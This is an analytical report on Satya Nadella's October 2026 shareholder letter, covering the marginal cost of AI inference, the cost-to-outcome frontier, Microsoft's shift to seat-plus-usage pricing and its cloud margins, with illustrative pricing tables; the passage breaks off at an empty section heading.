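# Satya Nadella's October 2026 annual letter: the cost of AI, the cost-to-outcome frontier and Microsoft's ecosystem

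## What the letter says

Satya Nadella, the chairman and chief executive of Microsoft, argued in his October 2026 annual letter to shareholders that artificial intelligence has changed the economics of software. Every answer from an AI system costs money to produce, so customers will increasingly compare what they spend on AI with the results they get. Nadella wrote that Microsoft aims to give them better results for their money, and that it is building a platform on which other businesses create more value than Microsoft keeps.

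The letter had appeared by 22 October, when the Indian magazine Open covered it in *Microsoft’s AI strategy* (2026). The fullest account comes from the news agency ANI, whose report the Times of Oman ran the next day as *Microsoft working to reduce AI costs, expand ecosystem as global adoption rises* (2026). Quotations from the letter here come from ANI's report. ANI paraphrases some passages, including the sentence on marginal cost, which most of the argument depends on.

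### A report that is also advocacy

An annual shareholder letter is a chief executive's own account of the past year and the plans for the coming years. US securities law separately requires a yearly report, the Form 10-K, which contains audited accounts and a long list of risks. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) warns that the company's investments in cloud and AI infrastructure will keep raising its operating costs and "may decrease our operating margins". In the letter, Nadella writes that he is confident of the long-term returns. The two statements are compatible, but Nadella can make a case in the letter without setting out what could go wrong, which the company must do in the filing.

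Shareholders are only some of the letter's readers. Nadella addressed both the 2024 and the 2025 letters to "shareholders, colleagues, customers, and partners", and he published the 2025 one on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. VentureBeat's *What enterprises can take away from Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella’s shareholder letter* treated that letter as a strategic signal to the people who choose technology for large companies. In the 2026 letter, a shareholder can read the claim that customers will weigh AI spending against results as a forecast, but for a customer it is closer to a sales argument, since Microsoft offers to improve the ratio. A software firm that builds on Microsoft's cloud may take the line about others gaining more as a promise.

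Nadella is also making Microsoft's case to shareholders ahead of a vote. In the same week as the letter, Microsoft published its proxy statement, which sets out what shareholders will vote on at the annual meeting on 8 December. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, reported that the board had nominated John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, as two directors leave. Constantin also reported that Nadella's pay had fallen to $90.6 million because of weaker revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's games business, so Nadella has a financial stake in the results he describes. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the ballot includes a proposal for a report on how well Microsoft checks whether customers use its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. The proposal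 won over 26% of the vote at the 2025 meeting.

### The argument, point by point

Nadella's reasoning starts from inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer a request or carry out a task. A company trains a model before selling it, but pays for inference each time somebody uses the product. Suppliers count and price inference in tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that make up a model's input and output. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, here one more answer or finished task. For ordinary software, marginal cost is close to zero, but Nadella writes, in ANI's paraphrase, that inference is making it a vital factor in software economics.

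This is part of his larger claim that "Super Intelligence" is changing every organisation's inputs and outputs. Researchers usually reserve that term for AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Nadella must mean something looser, because he describes it as moving "from experimentation to broad adoption", which fits products already on sale. His argument about cost doesn't depend on the stronger sense, because even a less capable AI model uses chips and electricity every time it answers.

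Nadella's point about marginal cost leads him to predict that buyers will "measure the cost of tokens against the outcomes they produce". An outcome is a result that a customer values and can check, such as an insurance claim correctly settled. He calls the relation between the two the "cost-to-outcome" frontier (roughly, the best result obtainable at each level of spending) and says that Microsoft is focused on optimising it. Open Magazine illustrated the idea with examples such as saving employees' time, improving services and helping people make better decisions. These benefits are much harder to count than tokens, so only the cost side of the comparison can be measured precisely.

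The phrase dates from July, when Microsoft (2026) quoted Nadella in its annual results announcement as saying that the company was "advancing the frontier on the cost-to-outcome curve". On the earnings call the same day, which Microsoft (2026) published as a transcript, he connected the phrase to Microsoft's decision to separate the software around a model, including its instructions, memory and tools, from any one family of models, so that the company could replace one model with another. He was mostly making a claim about Microsoft's engineering then, but in October he made it a claim about how customers in general will behave.

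Microsoft has given customers a reason to think about tokens, which matter little to them under a flat fee. On the same call, Nadella said the company was moving from a per-user fee to a per-user fee plus a charge for consumption. It had just added usage-based billing to Cowork, a Copilot feature that carries out multistep tasks, and to GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant.

Nadella next writes that Microsoft is building "a frontier ecosystem", one that "enables others to build more value" through it "than is captured inside". He bases this on the breadth of Microsoft's technology and business models and on what he calls a platform- and partner-first approach. In Microsoft's *2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024), he traced the general idea to the company's founding in 1975 and to a belief in technology that would let others create their own. The 2026 letter goes further by claiming that others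 will gain more value than Microsoft captures, a quantitative comparison that could in principle be shown to be false.

Nadella says he is confident in the long-term returns on Microsoft's spending because of the demand it sees and the efficiencies it is achieving. He adds that this confidence begins with being "disciplined about what we build and who we build it for". He says the new infrastructure is for serving a diverse set of customers and running Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot. ANI quotes no rule for dividing capacity between these uses when there is too little for both, which is when discipline would require giving something up.

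Nadella also writes that Microsoft is bringing capacity into service faster while improving efficiency and cutting costs across its infrastructure. On the July call, Microsoft gave figures for the faster rollout. Over the fiscal year, it cut the "dock-to-live" time for new GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, by nearly 50% in its largest regions. This is the time between a chip's arrival at a data centre and its first work for a customer. Until then the chip, which is expensive and ages quickly, earns nothing. The company opened 88 data centres in the year, 31 of them in the last quarter. It also added a gigawatt of capacity that quarter, measured by the electric power data centres can draw, and expected to roughly double its total capacity in two years.

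The last theme is distribution. Nadella says Microsoft wants AI's benefits and economic value to be "shared and translated into lasting impact" for people, organisations and communities. He presents real-world benefit to countries, communities and businesses as part of the company's purpose, alongside the size of the commercial opportunity. This is the hardest of the letter's statements to test, because the passage ANI quotes does not specify who should receive which benefits, or how much.

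### The figures

Microsoft's fiscal 2026 ran from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform. Customers use it to rent computing power, storage and AI services from the company's data centres, and mostly pay for what they use. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works with the company's office software. Organisations buy it by the seat, meaning one paid licence for one user.

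| Measure | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $281.7 billion | $331.8 billion | 18% |
| Operating income | $128.5 billion | $155.2 billion | 21% |
| Microsoft Cloud revenue | about $169 billion (implied by the growth rate) | $214.4 billion | 27% |
| Azure revenue | over $75 billion | over $100 billion | 41% |
| Paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats | no figure in the 2025 letter | over 30 million | – |

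The fiscal 2026 figures in the letter match what Microsoft had already published. The July release has the same revenue, operating income and seat count, and the Form 10-K has the same totals and growth rates for Microsoft Cloud and the same growth rate for Azure. Exchange rates raised growth slightly. Without them, Microsoft put revenue growth at 16% and operating income growth at 19%.

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. Microsoft Cloud is a reporting category that covers Azure, the commercial cloud version of Microsoft 365 (including Copilot), the commercial part of LinkedIn, and Dynamics 365, a set of business applications. The category made up about 65% of the company's revenue. The letter gives only a threshold for Azure's revenue, but figures from the two letters suggest about $106 billion ($75 billion plus 41% growth), or roughly half of Microsoft Cloud.

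Operating income was a fair choice of profit figure. Net income rose more, by 31%, but partly because Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, produced a $5.0 billion gain after a $3.6 billion loss the year before. Without that gain and loss, net income rose by 22%, close to the rise in operating income.

The letter's reported numbers do not include costs, a real gap in a letter about marginal cost. The 10-K fills some of that gap. Microsoft's cost of revenue, the direct expense of supplying what it sold, rose by 21%, faster than sales. Profit still grew faster than sales because operating expenses, such as research and marketing, rose by only 7%. Microsoft Cloud's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell to 66%. Microsoft attributed the fall to investment in AI infrastructure and growing use of AI products, partly offset by efficiency gains. We would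 expect this pattern if Nadella is right that AI use carries a cost that older software did not.

The seat count has a different weakness. It measures licences that organisations have paid for, which they can do before any employee gets a useful result. By the letter's own standard, seats are a cost to the customer.

Newer results followed within days. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft earnings preview*, reported that Microsoft would now have two segments instead of three and disclose Azure's revenue every quarter. On 28 October the company announced revenue of $92.3 billion for July to September, up 19%, with Microsoft Cloud up 30% to $63.9 billion and Azure up 48%, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release. Demand was accelerating as shareholders read the letter, but the 48% and the letter's 41% may not cover quite the same business, because Microsoft previously reported growth for "Azure and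 other cloud services" and now reports it for "Azure".

### What changed from the 2025 letter

Nadella dated the previous letter 15 October 2025, and it came out on 21 October. Microsoft's page about it, *A letter to shareholders*, gives its slogan as "Thinking in decades, executing in quarters." The letter itself, Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), names security, quality and AI innovation as the company's three business priorities. Nadella called the first two non-negotiable and reported that Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its most urgent security work.

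Nadella does not mention tokens, inference or marginal cost in the earlier letter. He treats efficiency as an engineering matter, citing improvements in chips, systems and models that compound over time. He also lists many outcomes. Mercy, a large US health system, had saved its caregivers over 100,000 hours by documenting patient visits automatically, and the car retailer Carvana had cut incoming calls per sale by 45%. But he does not say what any of these outcomes cost, so a reader cannot tell whether Mercy's hours were cheap or expensive to save. The 2026 letter adds cost to the discussion of outcomes.

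Many other themes carry over from 2025, when Nadella was already writing about rapid expansion. Microsoft had added over two gigawatts of capacity that year and had more than 400 data centres. He described Azure AI Foundry, a service for building AI applications, as offering customers a choice of more than 11,000 models, many of them from other companies. He also featured Copilot prominently, reporting that 100 million people used a Copilot product each month, at home or at work. The 2026 figure of 30 million counts paid seats instead, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

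ANI's account of the 2026 letter does not mention security or quality. This is weak evidence that Nadella dropped them, since news agencies pick out what is new. Microsoft still wrote in its 10-K that "We prioritize security above all else", and Nadella returned to the security of AI agents in the 28 October results announcement. The subject had drawn scepticism in 2025, when Techzine's *Nadella positions Microsoft as the AI do-it-all company* noted that Microsoft had got into trouble by skipping critical security checks to launch products sooner.

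The 2026 letter also repeats Nadella's wish to spread AI's benefits, but his 2025 letter was more concrete. In 2025 he promised $4 billion in cash and AI cloud technology over five years for schools, colleges and nonprofits, and training programmes to help 20 million people earn AI credentials within two years. ANI reports no comparable sum or deadline from the 2026 letter.

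## Marginal cost: why AI changes what software costs and how it is sold

If every AI answer costs money to produce, as Nadella argues, software companies may have to change how they charge. Once a company has paid to write a conventional program, another copy costs almost nothing, so the company keeps nearly all the money from each further sale. With AI, the seller has to compute every answer separately, using chip time that could have gone to another customer.

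Agents, the AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, add to the cost because one instruction from a user can set off dozens of calls to a model. A flat monthly fee brings in the same amount however much a customer uses the product, but the cost of supplying it rises with use, so a seller can lose money on its heaviest users.

### What software cost before AI

The claim about conventional software fits programs that customers install on their own computers. But much business software runs in the cloud, where sellers were paying for servers, storage and support long before ChatGPT. In its Form 10-K, Microsoft says its cloud business has three economies of scale that lower its running costs. Large data centres supply computing at a lower cost per unit than small ones, pooling many customers keeps the equipment busier, and shared systems need less maintenance labour.

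The same filing shows roughly how large the costs are. Microsoft reported three segments in fiscal 2026, two of which matter here. Productivity and Business Processes includes Office, Microsoft 365 Copilot, LinkedIn and Dynamics. Intelligent Cloud includes Azure, server software and GitHub, the service where programmers store and work on code.

| Segment, fiscal 2026 | Revenue | Direct cost | Cost per dollar of revenue | Cost per dollar of added revenue |
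|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and Business Processes | $140.0 billion | $25.0 billion | 18 cents, down from 19 | 14 cents |
| Intelligent Cloud | $137.8 billion | $57.9 billion | 42 cents, up from 38 | 56 cents |

The last column shows the year's rise in direct costs divided by the year's rise in revenue. In Intelligent Cloud, where Microsoft sells computing power and access to AI models, each extra dollar of revenue came with 56 cents of direct cost, which is the pattern Nadella describes.

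The productivity segment fits his argument less well. Microsoft attributed the segment's higher costs to the AI infrastructure behind Copilot, yet its gross margin rose slightly because of efficiency gains in the commercial cloud version of Microsoft 365. Adding an AI assistant hasn't yet made office software a low-margin business. Copilot itself may still be expensive to supply, but the segment figures don't separate its costs from those of Outlook or LinkedIn.

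None of these figures is strictly a marginal cost. Direct costs include the depreciation of data centres, which Microsoft has to charge against profit whether or not anyone uses them. If a chip is idle, one more answer costs little more than the electricity. But few of Microsoft's AI chips can be idle for long. On the earnings call for July to September, the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that customer demand still exceeded supply (Microsoft, *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). When engineers freed some GPU capacity that quarter, Microsoft gave it to Foundry, its service for building AI applications, and earned revenue from it straight away. While supply is this short, the real cost of a Copilot request includes whatever a Foundry customer would have paid for the same chip time.

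Perhaps the bigger change is how much costs vary between users. Some people's email takes more storage than others', but the difference rarely matters to the seller. With AI, somebody who runs agents all day can use hundreds of times as much computing as a colleague who occasionally asks Copilot to tidy up a memo. A flat fee works best when customers use similar amounts, so it suits AI less well than email.

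### A hundred users on a flat fee

This example of how a flat fee can go wrong uses illustrative numbers, not Microsoft's costs. A company has 100 employees, each with a $30-a-month seat. Each request costs the seller $0.10, so the seller breaks even on a user who makes 300 requests a month. Ninety employees make 50 requests a month each, and the other ten make 1,500 each.

| Per month | 90 light users | 10 heavy users | All 100 |
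|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 4,500 | 15,000 | 19,500 |
| Revenue | $2,700 | $300 | $3,000 |
| Cost to the seller | $450 | $1,500 | $1,950 |
| Gross profit or loss | $2,250 | –$1,200 | $1,050 |

The seller makes money only because the light users subsidize the heavy ones. Ten of the 100 users account for 77% of the cost. If those ten double their use, the cost rises to $3,450 and the seller loses $450 a month, even though the other 90 have changed nothing.

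Gyms have sold flat-fee memberships on these terms for decades, which works because nobody can use a treadmill for more than a few hours a day. Office software had a similar limit. A heavy user in the example who doubled to 3,000 requests a month would make more than 140 every working day, which is a lot for a person but very little for an agent that works overnight.

Nadella says agents changed his mind. In June 2026 he told Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, that "there is real marginal cost to software" and that this had become clear to him with agents (*An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*). Before that, he said, better hardware and more efficient software had let Microsoft keep adding features to Microsoft 365 without raising its price for more than a decade. He contrasted this with a customer that has a thousand agents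 working around the clock, all querying Work IQ, the store of a company's emails, documents and meetings that underlies Microsoft 365.

Raising the flat fee may make things worse for a seller in this position. At $60 a month, many of the people who make 50 requests would cancel, while the heavy users would stay because they would still be getting $150 worth of computing. The seller could also limit how much each person uses, send more requests to cheaper models or charge for use. Microsoft is doing some of each, but the change in how it charges is the one customers see on their bills.

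### Falling prices and growing use

One objection is that the problem Nadella describes is temporary, because tokens keep getting cheaper. If the cost of a request in the example fell from ten cents to one, the seller would break even at 3,000 requests, and serving the whole company would cost only $345 a month, even after the heavy users doubled their use.

Microsoft's own costs per token have fallen. On its July 2025 earnings call, Microsoft reported that, for the GPT-4o family of models, software improvements alone let it produce 90% more tokens from the same GPU than a year earlier. If the GPU costs the same to run, that makes each token about 47% cheaper. In April 2026 Microsoft reported a 40% improvement in throughput for the models that Copilot used most, and in October it reported a gain of more than 50% in a single quarter for Copilot workloads. The figures cover different workloads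 and periods, so multiplying them would give a misleading total.

These are measures of efficiency. A customer would want to know the price at constant capability, meaning what an equally good answer costs at two different dates. Efficiency gains may or may not lower that price. The closest thing to a constant-quality comparison in the October call was Nadella's claim that GitHub Copilot Fusion, which combines several models on one programming job, delivers frontier-level quality at up to 77% lower cost. But 77% is the best case, and the comparison is between two current ways of doing the work, so it isn't an annual rate of decline.

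At Microsoft, prices have recently moved the other way. Hood told investors that token pricing in July to September was higher than the company had expected, and that higher revenue per token had helped Foundry's results. She connected this with demand for high-quality models. An answer of a given quality can get cheaper while the average price of a token rises, because customers keep moving to better models. Hood also mentioned higher costs for memory and storage, so not all hardware is getting cheaper.

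A less flattering explanation is that a company with more customers than capacity has little reason to cut prices. When Microsoft's engineers made its GPUs more productive that quarter, it used the gain to sell more tokens. That helped customers who had been waiting for capacity, but Microsoft's lower costs did not necessarily reduce the price they paid. According to ARPU, a business newsletter, the trading firm Citadel Securities argues that high inference costs are useful because they show that computing is scarce, push buyers towards more efficient models and direct capacity to the work that justifies the expense.

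Use has also grown quickly. In a January 2026 post, Nadella reported that more than 250 customers were on track to process over a trillion tokens each on Foundry that year. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $1 million. In October, he reported that agents opened more than a third of all pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) on GitHub, six times as many as six months earlier. Copilot's daily users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year.

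Copilot's use seems to have grown at least as fast as its efficiency, though the comparison is rough because the measures don't cover exactly the same activity. A 50% gain in throughput would let the same machines serve 50% more users if each person's use stayed the same, so the rise in daily users alone would have used up that gain. Microsoft also reported that the number of automated tasks in Copilot had nearly doubled since July. If each task takes as much work as before, twice as many tasks on machines that are 50% more productive would need about a third more machines.

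A rebound effect occurs when something becomes cheaper and people use more of it, which cancels part of the expected saving, or sometimes more than all of it. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Copilot's figures don't prove that the same thing is happening with AI, since people may be using Copilot more because it's better. Microsoft announced its biggest Copilot update to date in the same quarter.

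If the price halves, the total bill rises when use more than doubles. If the price falls by 90%, use has to grow more than tenfold for the bill to rise. In general, when the price falls by a fraction *d*, the bill rises if use grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 – *d*).

For AI, it helps to break use down further:

*Bill = tasks × model calls per task × tokens per call × price per token*

Only the last term is a price. In another illustrative example, a question to a chatbot might take one call and 2,000 tokens, while an agent working on a similar problem might make 40 calls of 10,000 tokens each. The agent would use 400,000 tokens, 200 times as many as the chatbot. Even if the price per token then fell by 90%, the agent's work would cost 20 times as much as the chatbot's answer did before the price fell. The customer might still be better off, depending on the cost of each successful result.

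A rebound of this size requires new things to do. A company that has to process 10,000 insurance claims a month won't process 20,000 because the software got cheaper. Nadella (2026) makes both parts of this argument in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, his essay of 6 December, but doesn't connect them. He writes that many well-defined business tasks are already "getting saturated", so a more capable model adds little and firms can reduce their bills by moving these tasks to cheaper models. He also expects cheaper intelligence to lead companies to redesign work that they had organised around the limits of human time and attention, and to find new sources of value, which should increase their bills. A company that only moves tasks to cheaper models will save money, but one that also redesigns its work and finds new uses could easily spend more than it does now.

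Lower costs affect usage differently under a flat fee. Someone with a Copilot seat already pays nothing extra for another request, so a fall in Microsoft's costs gives them no new reason to make more. Usage grows instead because Microsoft can afford to include more in the seat, such as longer tasks or agents that keep running in the background. With usage-based billing, customers benefit from a price cut directly and decide whether to save the money or use more.

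A flat fee also gives people no reason to limit their use of AI. ARPU summarised a TechCrunch report that the engineers who used the most tokens were about twice as productive as those who used fewer, but used ten times as many tokens and produced more bugs and rewrites. On those figures, the heavy users' extra output took nine times as many tokens as a lighter user would need for the same amount of work. Better engineers may simply use more AI, so the extra tokens may not have caused the doubling. Still, paying by the token would give an employer a reason to look into this that paying by the seat does not.

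Microsoft has had the same trouble with its own staff. *Microsoft CEO admits AI tokenmaxxing is "addictive"* (Okemwa, 2026) reported in June that Nadella had told employees to stop wasting tokens. "Tokenmaxxing" is slang for using as many tokens as possible with little regard for the result. "I'm a tokenmaxxer too, it's addictive," Nadella said.

### A seat fee plus a meter

Microsoft is responding by keeping its per-user licences and adding charges for usage. *Microsoft's Q3 FY26 Take-Aways* (Foley, 2026) quotes Nadella as saying in April that any per-user business of Microsoft's "will become a per-user and usage business", whether in office work, coding or security. The licence covers a certain amount of AI use. Beyond that, or for more demanding features, customers spend credits, which are units of AI use that Microsoft charges for.

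The hundred-user example shows why a seller would want this. Suppose, again with invented prices, that the $30 seat now includes 300 requests and each further request costs the customer 12 cents.

| Per month | Customer's bill | Cost to the seller | Seller's gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $3,000 | $1,950 | $1,050 |
| Flat fee, heavy users double | $3,000 | $3,450 | –$450 |
| Seat plus usage | $4,440 | $1,950 | $2,490 |
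| Seat plus usage, heavy users double | $6,240 | $3,450 | $2,790 |

When the seller charges by use, growth in use adds to its profit instead of turning it into a loss. The customer now carries the risk that the seller carried before. Ten employees' use has raised the customer's bill to more than twice the old flat fee.

The main complaint about usage pricing is that bills are unpredictable. A finance department can plan for 100 seats at $30, but it may not find out until the end of the month that a team left an agent running all weekend. When Nadella told Stratechery that a seat is "a set of usage entitlements" that lets a customer budget, Thompson replied that people don't like usage pricing because "it could explode". Nadella agreed, and that was why he wanted to include a certain amount of use in each seat, with further consumption on top.

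Nadella argues that charging by usage makes everyone more careful. He told Thompson that personal computer software became bloated because "things were not priced for it", and that "Once you have consumption, everyone will optimize." By this reasoning, customers will ask exactly what they got for their money and leave suppliers that waste tokens. The letter's prediction that customers will compare the cost of tokens with outcomes rests on the same reasoning, and usage pricing does give them a motive to do so. The argument is a little convenient for Microsoft, though, because it turns customers' worry about the bill into a benefit. Customers can only economise if they can see which tasks are using the credits and whether those tasks are worth it.

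He was less enthusiastic about charging by results. He told Thompson that outcome-based pricing "is also called royalty", and that a customer who has had a great result doesn't necessarily want to share it. Customers who pay by use keep all the gain when AI works very well, but they also pay in full when it fails.

Microsoft has moved furthest toward usage-based pricing with GitHub Copilot, which it used to sell by the seat. It reported in October that credit consumption from agentic features on GitHub had more than doubled since usage-based billing began. So if paying by usage has discouraged programmers, their growing use of agents has more than made up for it. The figure measures the credits customers spent, not how much useful code they got for them. Brad Reback, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel, said on the call that the change had "unlocked a ton of revenue growth".

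Office workers will probably take up paying by use more slowly than programmers. Nadella pointed out that it is already normal in coding, and Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reported that Hood expects slower uptake among other customers. Even so, the number of Copilot customers actively consuming credits through usage-based billing grew by more than 75% in the quarter. Microsoft gave no starting number, so the rise could have been from 400 customers to 700 or from 40,000 to 70,000. Fast growth is also unsurprising because Microsoft had only recently introduced the billing on Copilot's Cowork feature. The figure counts customers, not credits, so a company that tried one small agent may count as much as one that runs thousands.

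Some of the next increase may happen by default. Millward reported in CRN, a trade magazine for technology resellers, that Microsoft would automatically turn on usage-based billing from 1 December for eligible services under Copilot Business licences. These are for small and midsize businesses, with up to 300 seats per customer. Each user would have a default limit of 4,000 Copilot credits a month. The reseller managing the account could change the limit or set it to zero to turn off the billing.

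At an assumed price of one cent a credit, the limit of 4,000 credits would come to $40 a user, more than the $30 seat in the example, and a company with 300 seats could owe up to $12,000 a month on top of its subscriptions. The limit does cap the bill, but small companies are the least likely to have someone watching for changes in their software contracts, and a customer that does nothing agrees by default to pay for extra use. A limit of zero would have protected them better, though fewer would then have discovered what the paid features can do. If the number of customers using credits jumps again in the December quarter, it will be hard to tell how many of them chose to use credits.

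Microsoft is making the change to increase revenue as well as to cover its costs. Nadella told investors that adding consumption charges to seats expands both the company's potential market and its average revenue per user. He said the IT department usually pays for seats, whereas individual business units will pay for agents that do valuable work for them, so charging for consumption gives Microsoft access to a second budget. Microsoft needs that budget because paid Microsoft 365 commercial seats grew by only 5% in the quarter, and Hood expects growth in the next one to come mainly from higher revenue per user. Microsoft's E7 bundle combines Copilot with security and agent-management tools at what Thompson described as about double the price. He asked whether Microsoft was trying to earn more from each user to offset a possible long-term decrease in seats.

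Both motives probably matter, and the price of credits should show over time which matters more. As its costs fell, a company that only wanted to cover them would charge less per credit or include more use in the seat. Nadella says Microsoft is doing something like including more use, and that the subscription keeps getting more valuable. He also doesn't want customers to buy too much and feel they are tokenmaxxing, because "that doesn't serve anybody's purpose".

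Microsoft is also selling an alternative to paying for AI by use. In the June interview, Nadella predicted that "unmetered intelligence" would be the biggest attraction of a Windows computer for businesses. A customer would buy a machine powerful enough to run AI models itself and spread the cost over several years, instead of paying a rising cloud bill. Each use would still have a marginal cost, because the computer uses electricity, but the bill would become predictable again. This will only suit work that a smaller, local model can do well enough.

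### The margin on Microsoft's cloud

If AI answers are expensive to supply, they should reduce Microsoft Cloud's gross margin. The margin was 68% in July to September 2025, according to a summary of that quarter's earnings call by the software company VectorShift, and fell to 66% in the same quarter of 2026.

| Period | Gross margin | Microsoft's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 68% | Forecast a further fall, to about 66%, because of AI investment and a shift in sales towards Azure |
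| Fiscal year to June 2026 | 66% | AI infrastructure and growing use of AI products, partly offset by efficiency gains |
| July–September 2026 | 66% | A shift in sales towards Azure, partly offset by better margins on individual products |
| October–December 2026 (forecast) | About 65% | The same |

A fall of two percentage points in gross margin amounts to a lot of money for a business as large as Microsoft Cloud. Its quarterly revenue grew by 30% over the year, while its direct costs, calculated from the rounded margins, grew by nearly 40%, from about $16 billion to about $22 billion. Its gross profit grew by about a quarter. Each extra dollar of revenue brought roughly 40 cents of direct cost, compared with an average of 32 cents per dollar a year earlier. The margin hasn't fallen steadily, however. Adam Wood, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, noted on the October call that it had improved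 from the previous quarter.

Microsoft's explanation has shifted too. For the fiscal year, it blamed AI infrastructure and growing use of AI products. By October it was saying that margins on individual products, mainly in Azure, had improved, and that the overall figure had fallen because Azure made up more of its sales. Both can be true at once. Suppose Azure has a margin of 55%, everything else in the cloud has 80%, and each brings in half the revenue. The overall margin is 67.5%. If Azure improves to 56% but grows to 60% of revenue, the overall margin drops to 65.6%, even though no product has become less profitable. (These margins are made up, since Microsoft reports only the total.)

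The new explanation is better news for shareholders than the old one, because it implies that Microsoft is getting more efficient at supplying AI. It is still consistent with Nadella's argument about marginal cost. Azure's growth came partly from Foundry, whose revenue more than tripled in a year, and Foundry customers pay Microsoft to run AI models. Microsoft is moving towards a business where each dollar of revenue costs more to earn, even as it runs that business more efficiently.

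Microsoft expects the pressure to continue. For October to December, Hood forecast that company-wide direct costs would rise by 26% to 27% and revenue by 18% to 19%. Some of the cost increase comes from a voluntary departure offer to employees, which is unrelated to inference. She expected the operating margin, which was 50% in the previous quarter, to be slightly lower than a year earlier.

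## The cost-to-outcome frontier

Microsoft's margins reflect the cost of supplying AI. Its customers have to work out how to get the result they want without paying for more AI than they need. Nadella's cost-to-outcome frontier describes the best result customers can get at each level of spending with the models, tools and methods available.

### From "eval-max" to a frontier

Nadella developed the idea in stages during 2026. On Microsoft's April earnings call, he said he wanted customers to be able to "eval-max their outcomes". An eval is a repeatable test of how well an AI system does a defined task, so he was talking about quality alone. He added cost in July, when he began to speak of a "cost-to-outcome curve".

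Nadella's examples in Microsoft's transcript of the July call don't all cover both cost and outcome. In GitHub Copilot, programmers accepted more of the code when they used a small in-house model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, and median token use fell by 10%, so quality and cost both seem to have improved. In Excel, the same model came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks at a much lower cost. But for Dynamics 365, he reported only that a new voice model had cut GPU costs by 89%. A buyer would also want to know whether the phone calls went as well as before.

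On the same call, Nadella complained that people talk about the frontier "as if it's one thing". Usually they mean the handful of most capable models. He said it was about "every firm having a frontier", with the choice, cost control and capability it needs. The October letter turned this into a forecast about customers, and Nadella described the idea at length in the December essay. He calls it "the frontier of economic utility" and contrasts it with the frontier of capability, meaning what AI can do at its limit.

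### What it takes to be on the frontier

Nadella writes about a firm finding a new "operating point" on the frontier, and about getting the same outcome at lower cost, but he doesn't formally define the term. His usage fits what economists call a Pareto frontier. A system is on the frontier if no other available system gives an equal or better outcome for less money, or a better outcome for the same money. Here is an invented example for a company that processes insurance claims.

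| System | Cost per claim | Claims settled correctly | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | $0.05 | 70% | Yes |
| Small model with better context | $0.08 | 82% | Yes |
| Older large model | $0.40 | 80% | No |
| Frontier model | $0.60 | 95% | Yes |

The frontier can move without the release of a new model. The older large model was on the frontier when the only cheaper system was worse and the only better one cost more. It is no longer there because the small model, with better context, now settles more claims for a fifth of the price.

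Switching from the small model to the frontier model, by contrast, moves the company along the cost-to-outcome frontier without advancing it, because the company gets more correct claims but pays more for them. Whether it should switch depends on how much a correct claim is worth, which the table doesn't include.

The frontier also differs between firms that have access to the same models. One insurer may have records organised well enough for a small model to process, while another has to pay for a frontier model to interpret scanned letters.

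The frontier compares outcomes with the cost of the whole job, which people can easily confuse with the price per token. A model that charges $1 per million tokens and uses 400,000 of them costs $0.40 for the job, while one that charges $5 per million but needs only 40,000 costs $0.20. Benchmark rank is also misleading because it leaves out cost. The top model may beat the next by one percentage point at ten times the price, and both can be on the frontier.

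Return on investment compares the value of a result with its cost. A company can lose money even with the most efficient system available if the task isn't worth doing. It can also earn a high return while overpaying, as when it uses a $5 system to save $50 of an employee's work but a $1 system would do the job equally well.

### The cost of one success

So far, the example has treated a wrong answer as simply a worse outcome. In practice, a company will often check the answer and try again if it's wrong. Suppose each attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *h*, and it succeeds with probability *p*. If the company catches every failure and each retry has the same independent chance of success, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average. So:

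*Expected cost per success = (a + h) / p*

A change in the cost of checking alone can reverse the formula's ranking of two models. Here, model A is the small model from the table and model B is the frontier model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $0.05 | $0.60 |
| Chance of success | 70% | 95% |
| Average attempts per success | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| Cost per success if checking costs $0.10 | $0.21 | $0.74 |
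| Cost per success if checking costs $2 | $2.93 | $2.74 |

The small model is much cheaper when an automatic test can check the answer for ten cents. When a person has to check it for $2, the frontier model is slightly cheaper, even though each attempt costs twelve times as much, because it creates less work for the checker. The two models cost the same when checking costs $1.49, or about three minutes of work by an employee who costs $30 an hour.

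At $2 a check, model A would lose even if it were free, because its 1.43 checks per success would cost $2.86. A company in this position gains more from better answers or quicker checking than from cheaper tokens, so lower AI prices from Microsoft would matter less to it than the letter suggests.

The formula assumes that the check catches every error. Suppose the ten-cent check catches only nine out of ten. The company now accepts some of model A's wrong answers, so it retries less often and its cost per accepted answer falls from 21.4 cents to 20.5. But about 4% of the answers it accepts from model A are wrong, compared with 0.5% from model B. If an undetected error, such as paying the wrong claimant, costs the company more than about $15, model B becomes the better buy.

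The formula also assumes that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If model A always gets the same 30% of claims wrong, retrying them never works, and the company keeps paying for attempts until someone stops them. Smaller differences between claims also raise the cost. If model A succeeds 95% of the time on half of the claims and 45% on the other half, its average is still 70%, but with ten-cent checks the average cost per success rises from 21.4 cents to 24.6, because the extra retries on the difficult claims cost more than the easy claims save.

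### Stigler and the price of a Chevrolet

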